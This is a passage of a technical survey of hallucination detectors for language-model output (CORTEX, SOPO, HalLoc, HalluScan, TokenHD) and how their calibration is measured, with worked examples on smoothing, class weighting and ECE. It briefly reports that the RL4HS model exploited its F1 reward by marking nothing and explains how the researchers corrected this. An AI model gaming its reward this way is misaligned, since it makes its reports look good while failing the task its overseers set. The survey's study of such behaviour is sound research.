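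*Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) reports that the original annotators missed a substantial number of hallucinations, and it uses two re-annotated versions of the test data. If a detector finds one of the missed errors, the original labels count it as a false positive, which lowers the detector's measured precision. A probe trained on those labels would also learn scores that are too low for the kinds of error the annotators tended to miss, which is the opposite of the bias in Claude's entity labels.

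### Reading the same answer twice

Furumai, Haruta and colleagues (2026), in *CORTEX*, start from the idea that a document should change how a language model represents the words it supports, and have a weaker effect on words it doesn't. They give a finished answer to an open model twice, once with the question and the retrieved documents and once with the question alone. For each token, they subtract the second set of final-layer activations from the first:

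Δᵢ = *h*ᵢ(with documents) − *h*ᵢ(without documents).

The open model doesn't have to be the one that wrote the answer, so the method also works on text from closed models.

A supported word can still have a small difference. Suppose a document gives the price of a ticket as 12 euros, and an answer first repeats the price and then says that two tickets cost 24. The "24" depends on the document only through the "12" already in the answer, so removing the document changes its representation less. CORTEX therefore calculates a second quantity,

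*c*ᵢ = Δᵢ − Σ *α*ᵢⱼ Δⱼ,

where the sum runs over earlier tokens in the answer and *α*ᵢⱼ is the attention that token *i* pays to token *j*, a measure of how much the model draws on *j* when it processes *i*. Comparing Δᵢ with *c*ᵢ shows how much of the documents' influence reached the token through earlier words.

A small neural network takes both quantities and gives the token a raw score. Furumai and colleagues train it on binary labels with cross-entropy, but weight the hallucinated tokens by the ratio of clean to hallucinated ones. If one token in twenty is hallucinated, each of those counts 19 times. This stops the network from calling everything clean, but it also changes the meaning of the scores. If the true chance of hallucination is *q*, the score with the lowest loss is

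19*q* / (19*q* + 1 − *q*).

A chance of 5% becomes a score of 0.50, 20% becomes 0.83, and 50% becomes 0.95. Platt scaling with a slope of 1 and a bias of −2.94 (minus the logarithm of 19) would undo the distortion, but temperature scaling would not.

### Smoothing four tokens

Annotators usually mark runs of tokens, while raw scores jump up and down within a phrase. CORTEX smooths them by considering every possible way of labelling the tokens as clean or hallucinated. Each labelling gets a weight, the product of two kinds of factor:

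- for each token, its raw score *s* if the labelling calls it hallucinated, or 1 − *s* if it calls it clean
- for each pair of neighbours, a constant *p*(stay) if they have the same label, or 1 − *p*(stay) if their labels differ.

A token's smoothed score is the total weight of the labellings in which it is marked as hallucinated, divided by the total weight of all labellings. The standard forward-backward algorithm computes this score without listing every labelling.

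As an example, take the four tokens "in", "March", "18" and "99", with raw scores of 0.2, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.9. There are 16 possible labellings. Going by the raw scores alone, the best one calls only "March" and "99" hallucinated, with a weight of 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.389. Calling all four hallucinated has a weight of only 0.065. But the first labelling changes label three times. With *p*(stay) at 0.993, that multiplies its weight by 0.007³, or about 0.0000003, while the labelling with no changes keeps 98% of its weight. The smoothed scores are:

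| Token | Raw score | Smoothed, *p*(stay) = 0.93 | Smoothed, *p*(stay) = 0.993 |
|---|---|---|---|
| in | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| March | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| 18 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 99 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

Smoothing fills the gap at "18", which is what an annotator marking the whole date would want. It also draws in the preposition.

In a longer text, smoothing can also suppress the scores on a real error. Suppose three tokens of a wrong year each have a raw score of 0.9, and the tokens on both sides score almost 0. The raw scores multiply the odds of marking the year by 9³, or 729, but marking it requires two changes of label, which divide those odds by about 20,000 when *p*(stay) is 0.993. The year's smoothed scores fall to about 0.04. With *p*(stay) at 0.93, they would be between 0.7 and 0.9.

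Furumai and colleagues use a setting of 0.993 to evaluate tokens and 0.93 to evaluate whole answers, because each works well for its purpose. The same token can therefore have two very different scores, and at most one of them can be the probability that the token is hallucinated.

### Results on RAGTruth

Furumai and colleagues tested CORTEX on the question-answering part of RAGTruth. They also applied their smoothing to two earlier probes that use only one pass over the answer, with the documents included. SAPLMA classifies the activations directly, while RAGLens first converts them into a larger set of features, few of which are active at once. The table shows the token-level results with Qwen3-8B as the open model and *p*(stay) set to 0.993.

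| Method | Average precision, raw | Average precision, smoothed | AUROC, raw | AUROC, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.418 | 0.508 | 0.882 | 0.916 |
| RAGLens | 0.458 | 0.507 | 0.908 | 0.929 |
| CORTEX | 0.534 | 0.594 | 0.916 | 0.937 |

CORTEX outperforms the older probes before any smoothing, so reading the answer twice helps. But smoothing the older probes' scores closes most of their gap with unsmoothed CORTEX. With Mistral-7B as the open model, smoothed RAGLens came within 0.021 of CORTEX on average precision and had a slightly higher AUROC. Scoring tokens by their improbability under the open model gave an AUROC of 0.47, slightly worse than chance.

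CORTEX is harder to compare with the strongest detectors of 2026, because most of them report F1. *SOPO* (Dong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) has the highest overall span F1 found on RAGTruth. Dong and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter language model to reason about a response and then list its hallucinated spans. They rewarded the model according to the F1 of its list, and when an attempt scored poorly, a larger model often gave hints without revealing the answer. The table gives character-level F1 in percent, as reported in *SOPO*.

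| Detector | Question answering | All three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SOPO | 63.9 | 63.3 |
| LettuceDetect, large version | 64.4 | 58.9 |
| RL4HS, 14 billion parameters | 54.8 | 58.3 |
| o3, prompted | 49.9 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 44.4 | 42.9 |

On question answering, the only part of the corpus that CORTEX uses, the older LettuceDetect is still slightly ahead of SOPO. LettuceDetect is a token classifier trained on the same corpus as CORTEX, so it would have been the natural comparison, but Furumai and colleagues did not include it. An average precision of 0.594 can't be converted into an F1, so these figures don't show which is better.

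GPT-5 found 71% of the marked characters, more than SOPO's 60%, but its precision was only 31%. Some of its apparent false alarms may be errors that the annotators missed.

Su, Hu and colleagues (2026) introduced RL4HS in *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection*, also using F1 as the reward. Their model drifted towards marking nothing, because an empty list earns the full reward on a clean response, while earning it on a response with errors requires exact spans. They corrected this by halving the training signal from clean responses.

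Dong and colleagues report an F1 of 84.8% on the easier task of detecting whether a response contains any hallucination. *Beyond Document Grounding* (2026) reports 81.8% for a detector half the size. CORTEX, which scores an answer by its highest token score, has an AUROC of about 0.90 on question answering.

### What the maximum and the smoothing do to calibration

Neither Obeso and colleagues nor Furumai and colleagues report ECE, a Brier score or any other measure of calibration. The measures they report depend only on the order of the scores, so readers have to judge calibration from how the detectors produce the scores.

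The maximum token score can be too low or too high as a score for the whole answer. If an answer makes five independent claims, each with a 20% chance of being wrong, the maximum is 0.2, which is much too low because the chance of at least one error is 67%. The maximum can also be too high because it selects the token whose score is most inflated by noise. If each clean token has a 1% chance of scoring above 0.5, independently of the others, a clean answer of 100 tokens has a 63% chance of containing at least one that does. Longer answers therefore get higher maxima even when they contain no errors.

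The entity probe avoids part of this problem because its loss applies directly to the highest token score in each entity. If training succeeds, that score should approximate the probability that Claude would label the entity hallucinated. This doesn't hold for the entity's other tokens, which only have to score lower than the highest one. It also doesn't hold for the highest score in a whole answer, which the SimpleQA system uses. If each token were highlighted according to its score, most of the scores shown would be ones that the final stage of training never fitted to a frequency.

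CORTEX's smoothing follows the rules of probability, but its assumptions don't fit the data. It assumes that clean and hallucinated runs last equally long, an average of 143 tokens at its *p*(stay) of 0.993. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* measured a 0.902 chance on RAGTruth that a hallucinated token is followed by another, which implies hallucinated runs of only about 10 tokens. The smoothing also assumes that half of all tokens are hallucinated in the long run, so it never corrects for the extra weight that hallucinated tokens had in training. The transition rates from RAGTruth would imply a share of 5.8%, close to the true share. Using those rates would probably bring the scores much closer to real probabilities.

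Even then, smoothing would multiply the raw scores as if each token provided separate evidence, but neighbouring scores often rest on the same clue. If a text consists of ten tokens that all score 0.6 because of one doubtful name, smoothing raises them to about 0.97. Smoothed scores will therefore tend to be too close to 0 or 1.

*Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion* shows that a detector's scores can get much worse while its labels stay about as accurate. The detector is a network that scores tokens, with an added layer that learns how labels follow one another. When the researcher read each token's score without considering its neighbours, AUROC fell from 0.845 to 0.630, but F1 hardly changed (0.242 and 0.245). Across such models, the forward-backward algorithm recovered up to 17.9 points of AUROC. The paper describes the poor scores as miscalibrated, but a low AUROC means they ranked tokens poorly,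 which recalibration with Platt or temperature scaling can't fix. Researchers did measure token-level calibration for HalLoc, which the next section covers.

### Why SHAM-Bench uses F1

Huang and Lane chose F1 as the main metric for SHAM-Bench partly because several of the systems they tested, including prompted models and models that generate a list of spans, return no comparable scores. They accept that AUROC and AUPRC can be useful "when systems output calibrated confidence scores". But both metrics depend only on the order of the scores, so they would also suit an uncalibrated token classifier such as LettuceDetect.

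F1 can compare every system in one table, but it doesn't reward a detector for giving graded scores. Mu-SHROOM converts binary spans into scores of 1 and 0, which allows a single ranking by correlation but penalises binary systems for scores they weren't designed to produce.

F1 also depends on how a benchmark averages it. On RAGTruth's question-answering part, the large LettuceDetect model has an F1 of 0.833 in SHAM-Bench and 0.644 in Dong and colleagues' results. SHAM-Bench averages over responses, so a response without hallucinations gets a perfect score if the detector marks nothing in it, while Dong and colleagues pool the characters of all responses.

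An F1 score at a single cut-off may not show why a detector fails. Huang and Lane tested a token classifier trained on PsiloQA, a dataset in which 96% of the training responses contain hallucinations. Its F1 was 0.556 on Mu-SHROOM, where errors are common, and 0.072 on RAGTruth's question answering, where they are rare. Huang and Lane found that the classifier marks far too much text as hallucinated on data with few errors. A higher cut-off would recover much of the lost performance, but only if the classifier still ranks the tokens well. Its AUPRC on RAGTruth would measure this, and since the classifier gives every token a score, researchers could calculate it without running a new model.

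## HalLoc: calibration measured token by token

Park, Kim and Kim (2025) measured the calibration of a hallucination detector on individual tokens in *HalLoc*. Their detector checks text about images, such as captions and answers to questions. Its calibration error was usually much larger on hallucinated tokens than on correct ones, which a single ECE over all tokens would hide. But much of this gap arises because hallucinated tokens are rare, and even a perfectly calibrated detector would have such a gap.

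### Errors inserted into true text

The dataset, also called HalLoc, contains 155,953 texts. Park and colleagues started with true answers, sentences and captions from existing image datasets. For each image they prepared questions with wrong answers, many modelled on mistakes that vision-language models tend to make. If a photograph shows a shelf and a glass window, for example, the wrong answer might be "glass shelf". GPT-4 then inserted the wrong answer into the true text and checked the result. In captions, 30% to 61% of insertions succeeded, depending on the type of error.

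Each hallucinated token is labeled with one of four error types: an object that isn't in the image, a wrong attribute, a wrong relationship between two objects, or a wrong scene, such as the place or the weather. An attribute error includes the object's name, so if a shelf exists but isn't glass, both words of "glass shelf" count as hallucinated. Crowd workers checked 300 samples and judged the marked tokens to be false in 91% of them.

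All of HalLoc's labels are binary, although the paper presents it as a dataset for graded detection. Only the detector's scores are graded. Park and colleagues tested how these scores respond to ambiguity by adding noise to parts of images that the text described correctly. The average hallucination score rose from 19.7% to 20.8%. They see this as a gradual shift, but an average can't show whether many scores rose slightly or a few rose a lot.

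### A separate detector and the generator's own probabilities

The detector, HalLocalizer, adds four linear heads to VisualBERT, a small model that processes text and an image together. Each head gives every token a score for one type of error. One version uses only the text and the image, and another also uses the final-layer activations of a larger vision-language model, such as InternVL.

The table compares HalLocalizer's F1 for any type of hallucination with that of a simpler method based on the probabilities that the vision-language model LLaVA assigns to each word.

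| Type of text | Texts | Average words | Hallucinated words | F1, HalLocalizer | F1, word probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 55,854 | 1.05 | 91% | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Sentences | 60,862 | 7.21 | 28% | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| Captions | 39,237 | 57.53 | 5% | 0.71 | 0.17 |

The short answers are no real test, since marking every word would also score about 0.95. On longer text, HalLocalizer is far better.

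Park and colleagues argue that a separate detector is also easier to calibrate than the language model itself. A language model divides its probability among a large vocabulary of possible next tokens, and all those probabilities would have to be right. A detector only has to estimate one yes-or-no probability per token for each type of error, and recalibrating it leaves the generated text unchanged.

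Another reason to prefer a separate detector is that the probability a model gives a word differs from the probability that the word is correct. If a picture shows a sofa, a model might give "sofa" and "couch" 0.45 each. Both words are correct, but each has a probability below one half. A model that can't tell whether the picture shows a sofa or a bed could also give "sofa" and "bed" 0.45 each, so rescaling these numbers alone can't separate the two cases.

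HalLocalizer was better calibrated in most comparisons. Park and colleagues calculated ECE separately for hallucinated and correct tokens, then averaged the two. InternVL's word probabilities had an average error of 83% on short answers, 72% on sentences and 56% on captions. Temperature scaling reduced these errors to 46%, 37% and 24%. The text-and-image version of HalLocalizer had errors between 1% and 18%, depending on the text and the type of hallucination.

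This comparison is uneven. InternVL didn't generate the texts, so its probabilities measure how likely it would have been to generate words from another source. HalLocalizer was also trained on 124,528 examples with the same kind of inserted errors, while InternVL was adjusted with a fitted temperature at most. InternVL's calibration error covers hallucinations of any type, while HalLocalizer's is reported separately for each type.

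Park and colleagues conclude that InternVL remains worse calibrated even after temperature scaling, but their caption results include exceptions. InternVL's scaled error of 24.07% is lower than that of the HalLocalizer version with InternVL activations on attributes (25.91%) and scenes (40.12%). On adaptive calibration error (ACE), which uses bins with equal numbers of tokens, scaled InternVL's 14.87% is lower than this version's error on all four types. The text-and-image version has a lower error than scaled InternVL on every type, by either measure.

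### Larger errors on hallucinated tokens

The table gives ECE on captions in percent, before and after temperature scaling.

| Detector and type of error | Hallucinated, before | Hallucinated, after | Correct, before | Correct, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text and image: object | 21.61 | 17.03 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| Text and image: attribute | 31.30 | 28.98 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| Text and image: relationship | 21.31 | 18.77 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
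| Text and image: scene | 22.02 | 20.45 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| With InternVL activations: object | 37.29 | 34.34 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| With InternVL activations: attribute | 51.34 | 51.22 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| With InternVL activations: relationship | 44.07 | 40.68 | 0.17 | 0.63 |
| With InternVL activations: scene | 81.98 | 79.86 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| InternVL word probabilities: any | 46.47 | 16.51 | 64.86 | 31.63 |

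Both versions of HalLocalizer have far larger errors on hallucinated tokens than on other tokens. Park and colleagues say this holds for all models and datasets, but InternVL's word probabilities show the reverse in all three kinds of text. Some of HalLocalizer's results on short answers and sentences also show the reverse, mainly for attributes.

Park and colleagues publish no reliability diagrams, which would show the observed frequency at each score, and they don't explain how they calculate ECE for one class. The simplest method is to apply the usual formula to the hallucinated tokens alone. Every bin then has an observed frequency of 100%, so the error is the average of 1 minus the score. For correct tokens, it is the average score. With this method, ECE and ACE should be equal, and before temperature scaling they differ by less than 0.6 percentage points in 44 of HalLocalizer's 48 pairs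 of results.

If this is the method, a calibrated detector must also have unequal errors. Let π be the fraction of tokens that are hallucinated. A calibrated detector's average score is π, which implies that

error on hallucinated tokens / error on correct tokens = (1 − π) / π.

About 1% of caption tokens are hallucinated objects, so a calibrated detector's error on those tokens would be about 99 times its error on the other tokens. The text-and-image version of HalLocalizer has an error of 21.61% on the hallucinated tokens. A calibrated detector with that error would have an error of about 0.22% on the other tokens, and HalLocalizer's is 0.14%.

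The large error on hallucinated objects is therefore a poor measure of calibration. It arises mostly because the detector fails to recognise many of them. At its chosen cut-off, this version finds 70% of their tokens. Rescaling the scores won't fix this serious weakness, which requires a detector that distinguishes hallucinated tokens better.

Temperature scaling may have made some scores less accurate. In captions, it reduced HalLocalizer's error on hallucinated tokens but raised it on correct tokens for every hallucination type. About 0.2% of caption tokens are scene errors. Under the same assumption about the formula, the text-and-image version's average score for scene errors rose from about 0.18% to 0.33% after scaling. The average of the errors on hallucinated and correct tokens fell, but the scores became too high overall.

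### What to report when hallucinations are rare

In captions that contain a hallucination, 5.35% of tokens are hallucinated, so a detector that gives every token a score of 0.0535 has an ECE of zero but cannot show which tokens are hallucinated.

The table compares it with a hypothetical detector on 10,000 tokens, 535 of them hallucinated. This detector gives 500 tokens a score of 0.9, and 350 of these are hallucinated. It gives the other 9,500 a score of 0.01, and 185 of these are hallucinated. The last column shows the same detector after recalibration, which changes the scores to the observed frequencies of 0.70 and 0.019.

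| Measure | 0.0535 on every token | Invented detector | Recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.019 | 0 |
| Average error on hallucinated tokens | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Average error on correct tokens | 0.054 | 0.024 | 0.030 |
| Brier score | 0.051 | 0.031 | 0.029 |
| Brier skill score | 0 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| AUPRC | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The useless detector gets a better ECE than the invented one. *TCE* (2023) describes the underlying problem in real data with rare classes: when most predictions fall in one bin, ECE does little more than compare the average score with the average label. ACE spreads the tokens over more bins, but when only one token in twenty is hallucinated, most of those bins still contain easy, correct tokens.

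The errors by class reveal the useless detector, which has an error of 0.95 on hallucinated tokens. They show how far the scores on hallucinated tokens are from 1, so they are worth reporting together with the hallucination rate. But they don't measure calibration, and in the example, recalibration makes both of them worse.

The Brier score ranks all three detectors correctly, but even the useless one has a low score because hallucinations are rare. Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, use the Brier skill score to correct for this:

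skill = 1 − Brier score / (π(1 − π)).

The denominator is the Brier score of a detector that gives every token the overall hallucination rate. A skill of 0 means that a detector does no better than this baseline, and 1 is perfect. AUPRC adds a check on ranking. The observed hallucination rate among high-scoring tokens is also useful to report, because a low ECE can hide miscalibration there. Only 70% of the tokens that the invented detector scores at 0.9 are hallucinated, yet its ECE is 0.019.

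### HalluScan and whole responses

A detector that scores whole responses can also do well on calibration and poorly on ranking, or the reverse. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested six methods on 600 answers from four language models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters.

| Method | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Self-evaluation: the model rates its own claims | 0.688 | 0.390 |
| Self-consistency: agreement among five sampled answers | 0.638 | 0.372 |
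| Entailment: another model tests the claims against evidence | 0.584 | 0.368 |
| Semantic entropy: spread of meanings among five answers | 0.527 | 0.083 |
| Judgement by another language model | 0.510 | 0.392 |
| Retrieval of evidence, followed by entailment | 0.454 | 0.510 |

Cherif concludes that semantic entropy gives the most trustworthy probabilities and may be better suited than self-evaluation to decisions that weigh risks. The evidence is weak. About 56.5% of the answers were hallucinated, so scoring every answer 0.565 would give an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5. Semantic entropy's AUROC is only slightly above 0.5. Its original scores also tended to be higher for correct answers than for hallucinated ones, because the small models' correct answers varied more. Cherif reversed the scores by subtracting each from 1, and the ECE of 0.083 applies to the reversed scores.

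Self-consistency's scores were too low, which is easier to fix than semantic entropy's weaker ranking of answers. Most of the scores were between 0.05 and 0.20, but 39% to 69% of the answers in that range were hallucinated. Platt scaling on labelled answers could raise the scores to about the right level. It couldn't improve semantic entropy's ranking, since Shen proves that no strictly increasing correction changes AUROC. Self-consistency is therefore the better choice for deciding which answers to check, despite its ECE of 0.372.

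### Changes of domain and generating model

A detector can lose its calibration just because hallucinations become rarer. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* uses data in which 53% of PsiloQA tokens and 5.6% of RAGTruth tokens are hallucinated. Suppose a detector is calibrated on PsiloQA, and RAGTruth differs only in this rate. Then about 5% of the RAGTruth tokens it scores at 0.5 would be hallucinated, and about 32% of those it scores at 0.9. Platt scaling could correct this shift through its bias term.

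Cut-offs have the same problem. In HalluScan, 93% of the answers to science questions were hallucinated, compared with 2.5% of the answers to commonsense questions. Cut-offs chosen on the science questions averaged an F1 of 0.06 on the commonsense ones, where marking every answer as hallucinated would give 0.05.

The right correction can also depend on the generating model. Shen tested the stated confidence of small language models on multiple-choice questions and found an average ECE of 0.157 with a single temperature for all models and tasks, 0.155 with one fitted per task, and 0.072 with one fitted to each combination of model and task.

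There appears to be no 2026 test of whether a token-level hallucination detector stays calibrated on prose from a new domain or a new generating model. The closest studies measure other things:

- *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion* found that AUROC fell from 0.840 to 0.808 on text from unseen models. Across datasets it was 0.744 from PsiloQA to RAGTruth and 0.634 in the other direction.
- *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (2026) reports that calibration reduced its detector's ECE from 0.142 to 0.031, but it measures transfer to other models and domains by AUROC, which fell by less than 3.5 percentage points.
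- *Fine-Grained Generative Hallucination Detection and Correction for Aerial Image Captioning* (2026) applies HalLocalizer to aerial photographs after further training on the new captions, and evaluates it by precision, recall and F1.

Gros and Devanbu did test token calibration on new datasets, but for computer code. They had GPT-4o write programs and used stronger models to find the smallest repair that passed the tests. They counted the tokens that the repair changed as wrong. A probe on a model with 0.5 billion parameters estimated the probability that each token was correct. The table shows the probe's results with all four datasets in the training data, and with the test dataset left out. "Rescaled" means after Platt scaling on labelled examples from the test dataset.

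| Test data | ECE | Brier skill | ECE, rescaled | Brier skill, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four, included in training | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| HumanEval+, left out | 0.16 | −1.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| MBPP+, left out | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| LiveCodeBench, left out | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| RepoCod, left out | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The skill scores show that the probe loses most of its ability to tell wrong tokens from right ones when it is transferred, even though its ECE is low on two of the four datasets and rescaling fixes it on the other two. On HumanEval+, rescaling removes the ECE by moving almost every score to the average error rate, which leaves the probe with no skill. The table somewhat exaggerates the loss, because a probe tested on the pooled datasets can raise its skill score just by recognising which datasets contain more errors. It can't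 do this when Gros and Devanbu test each dataset against its own error rate.

Gros and Devanbu also applied a probe trained only on code to 1,200 answers in ordinary language, scoring each answer as a whole. The probe's AUROC was 0.72, but it was overconfident. After Platt scaling on the new data, its Brier skill score was 0.07.

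## TokenHD: training on averaged judgements from several models

The entity probes, CORTEX and HalLocalizer were trained on binary labels. Min and colleagues trained their detector, TokenHD, on graded labels produced without human annotators. Four language models checked each training text for errors, and a token's label is a weighted average of how often they marked it. Several Mu-SHROOM teams collected similar votes for every response they checked, but TokenHD uses them only for training. After that, one small model scores every token in a response in a single pass.

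The texts are solutions to mathematical problems, with no source document to check against. A hallucination here is a wrong calculation, an invalid inference or a false claim.

### How the critics mark errors

GPT-4o-mini wrote two solutions to each training problem, and about 49,000 solutions remained after filtering. The models that marked them, called critics, were OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4.1, the Qwen team's QwQ-32B, and R1-Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model from DeepSeek. Each critic received the problem and the solution, with instructions to copy the exact text of every distinct error, or to answer "No errors!".

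The critics often misquote the solution. On average, only 64% of their fragments match it word for word, and for R1-Qwen3-8B the figure is 27%. o4-mini then searches for the original wording of each unmatched fragment in up to three rounds, which raises the average to 98%. The remaining fragments are discarded.

Each critic checks a solution several times. If it marks a token in three of four checks, its score for that token is 0.75. Suppose a solution contains "12 × 15 = 170, so the tickets cost 170 euros". The second "170" follows correctly from the wrong product, and the critics' instructions don't cover whether to mark it. Every check might therefore mark the first "170", but only some the second. A score of 0.5 on the second would then reflect the lack of a rule rather than doubt about the arithmetic, much like human annotators' disagreements over span boundaries.

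### Learning a weight for each critic

The token's label combines the four critics:

label = Σ *w*ₖ × (fraction of critic *k*'s checks that marked the token),

where the weights *w*ₖ add up to 1. Min and colleagues choose the weights that minimise the average squared difference between these labels and reference scores on a small held-out set. The reference scores come from GPT-5 and o3, which were too expensive to label the whole training set. The result is about 0.60 for o4-mini, 0.30 for GPT-4.1 and 0.09 for QwQ-32B, which leaves about 0.01 for R1-Qwen3-8B. Two separate held-out sets gave nearly the same weights.

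With these weights, o4-mini's marks largely determine which labels exceed 0.5. A token that it marks in every check gets at least 0.60, and one that it never marks gets at most 0.40. The other critics can affect whether a label exceeds 0.5 only when o4-mini marks the token in some checks but not others. Filtering increases o4-mini's influence, because Min and colleagues discard a flawed solution if its highest label is below 0.5. A flawed solution in which o4-mini marks nothing therefore never reaches the training set, whatever the other critics mark. This removes many of the solutions on which the critics disagreed most.

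Min and colleagues tested the labels by comparing them with the GPT-5 and o3 references at a cut-off of 0.5. The table gives token-level F1 on flawed solutions, in percent.

| Critics | Equal weights | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 60.2 | 78.2 |
| Without R1-Qwen3-8B | 66.8 | 78.8 |
| Only GPT-4.1 and o4-mini | 70.0 | 78.8 |

Including weak critics makes results much worse under equal weights. Under learned weights, it does almost no harm but doesn't help either. The cut-off probably explains part of the difference between the two weightings. With four equal weights, a token that o4-mini and GPT-4.1 always mark and the others never mark gets exactly 0.5, which doesn't exceed the cut-off. A lower cut-off for the equal weights would have recovered such tokens.

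Detectors trained on the labels showed the same advantage for learned weights. They also did better than a detector trained on o4-mini's labels alone, so the other critics seem to improve training even though they rarely move a label across 0.5. Testing graded against binary labels would require training on the same labels rounded to 0 and 1, which this comparison doesn't do.

The learned weights may also favour habits that the models share. GPT-5, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 all come from OpenAI, and models from one developer may be alike in, for example, how much of an equation they mark.

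### What the weighted loss does to the scores

The plain training loss for a token with label *p* and score *s* is the cross-entropy −*p* log *s* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *s*). It is lowest at *s* = *p*, so it teaches the detector to reproduce the critics' weighted vote. Since few tokens have high labels, Min and colleagues found that the imbalance pushed the detector towards low scores, and they added weights:

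−*a* *p* log *s* − *b*(1 − *p*) log(1 − *s*).

For each solution, *b* is the fraction of tokens with labels above a threshold and *a* is the remaining fraction. If 10% of the tokens have labels above the threshold, *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.1.

To find the score that minimises this loss, set its derivative to zero:

−*ap* / *s* + *b*(1 − *p*) / (1 − *s*) = 0, which gives *s* = *ap* / (*ap* + *b*(1 − *p*)).

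The weights therefore multiply the odds of hallucination by *a*/*b*. With *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.1, the probability for a token flagged by 20% of equally weighted critics rises from 0.2 to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 0.69. CORTEX's weighting has the same effect on binary labels.

*Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning* (Caplin, Martin and Marx, 2022) proves this formula for a broad class of losses, with the true probability in place of the label. The paper also tests the formula by training a network to detect pneumonia in 112,120 chest X-rays. The network's scores were calibrated when both classes had equal weight. With a weight of 0.9 or 0.99 on pneumonia, the scores were far too high, by about as much as the formula predicts, and inverting the formula restored calibration.

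TokenHD is harder to correct because its weights differ between solutions. The table shows the formula applied to three solutions with different fractions of tokens above the threshold.

| Who marks the token in every check | Label | Score if 5% of tokens are above | Score if 10% are above | Score if 30% are above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B only | 0.09 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| 20% of equally weighted critics | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
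| GPT-4.1 only | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| o4-mini only | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.78 |

The score passes 0.5 when the label exceeds the fraction of tokens above the threshold. In a solution with few errors, an objection from one minor critic can therefore be enough to mark a token. The scores can also reverse the order of the labels. A label of 0.30 in the first solution gets a higher score than a label of 0.60 in the third. Inverting the formula requires the fraction of tokens above the threshold, which is unknown for a new solution, so Platt scaling on labelled solutions would be more practical. The scores in the table minimise the loss. A real detector's scores will differ somewhat because it has to average over solutions it can't distinguish.

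The printed formula also makes the loss 0 for clean solutions, whatever scores the detector gives, because *b* is 0 when every label is 0. Min and colleagues added a small set of clean solutions to balance the training data, but the detector would learn nothing from them under this formula. Their program may calculate the weights differently.

The weighting improved F1 on flawed solutions in all four mathematical benchmarks. Min and colleagues kept the fraction of unmarked tokens in correct solutions near 96% with and without the weights, so the gain can't come only from marking more text. *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) found no such benefit for clinical prediction models after balancing the classes in ten medical datasets by resampling, which resembles weighting. Average changes in AUROC ranged from −0.002 to −0.01, while Brier scores worsened by 0.029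 to 0.080. Rebalancing may still help a token detector rank tokens.

### Results on flawed and correct solutions

Min and colleagues trained versions of TokenHD from Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives token-level F1 on flawed solutions and the fraction of tokens left unmarked in correct ones, both in percent and at a cut-off of 0.5. Math-500 and AIME 2025 are sets of competition problems. The Qwen3 rows give results for the original models, prompted to find errors.

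| Model | Math-500, flawed | Math-500, correct | AIME 2025, flawed | AIME 2025, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenHD, 0.6B | 63.6 | 94.8 | 64.3 | 89.3 |
| TokenHD, 8B | 64.6 | 98.7 | 68.9 | 95.8 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 9.9 | 98.9 | 6.5 | 95.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.5 | 99.8 | 48.9 | 99.7 |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 44.0 | 99.8 | 40.1 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 46.6 | 98.6 | 56.2 | 100 |
| QwQ-32B | 55.1 | 99.8 | 56.2 | 99.3 |
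| o4-mini | 71.4 | 99.9 | 76.1 | 100 |

Training greatly improved the smallest model, which ended up well ahead of QwQ-32B on flawed solutions. But it also wrongly marked about 5% of the tokens in correct Math-500 solutions, compared with 0.2% for QwQ-32B. The weighted loss inflates scores, which would have this effect at a fixed cut-off. On Math-500, a larger detector mainly reduces these false alarms. Going from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters cut them by three quarters but raised F1 by only 0.9 points. That gain is smaller than an unexplained discrepancy in the paper, which gives the 8B detector's F1 as 64.6 in the main results and 60.7 in a test of different cut-offs.

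TokenHD transferred well to science and finance questions, with an F1 of 64 to 66 for the 8B version. It did worse on Math-500 solutions from another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, with an F1 of 41.4. Adding Gemini's solutions to a broader training set raised that only to 42.5. For GPT-4o-mini's answers to programming problems, adding code examples to the training data raised F1 from 49.4 to 73.6.

Min and colleagues also tried merging the parameters of a mathematics detector and a code detector. One merged version marked 73% of the tokens in Gemini's correct Math-500 solutions as hallucinated. Its scores had probably shifted upwards overall, in which case recalibration might fix this.

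### Graded scores against binary marks

Min and colleagues computed AUROC and AUPRC over the pooled tokens of all flawed solutions in each benchmark. They used TokenHD's graded scores, but for each critic they scored marked tokens as 1 and the rest as 0. The table compares the 8B detector with o4-mini, the strongest critic.

| Measure and model | Math-500 | OlympiadBench | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
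|---|---|---|---|---|
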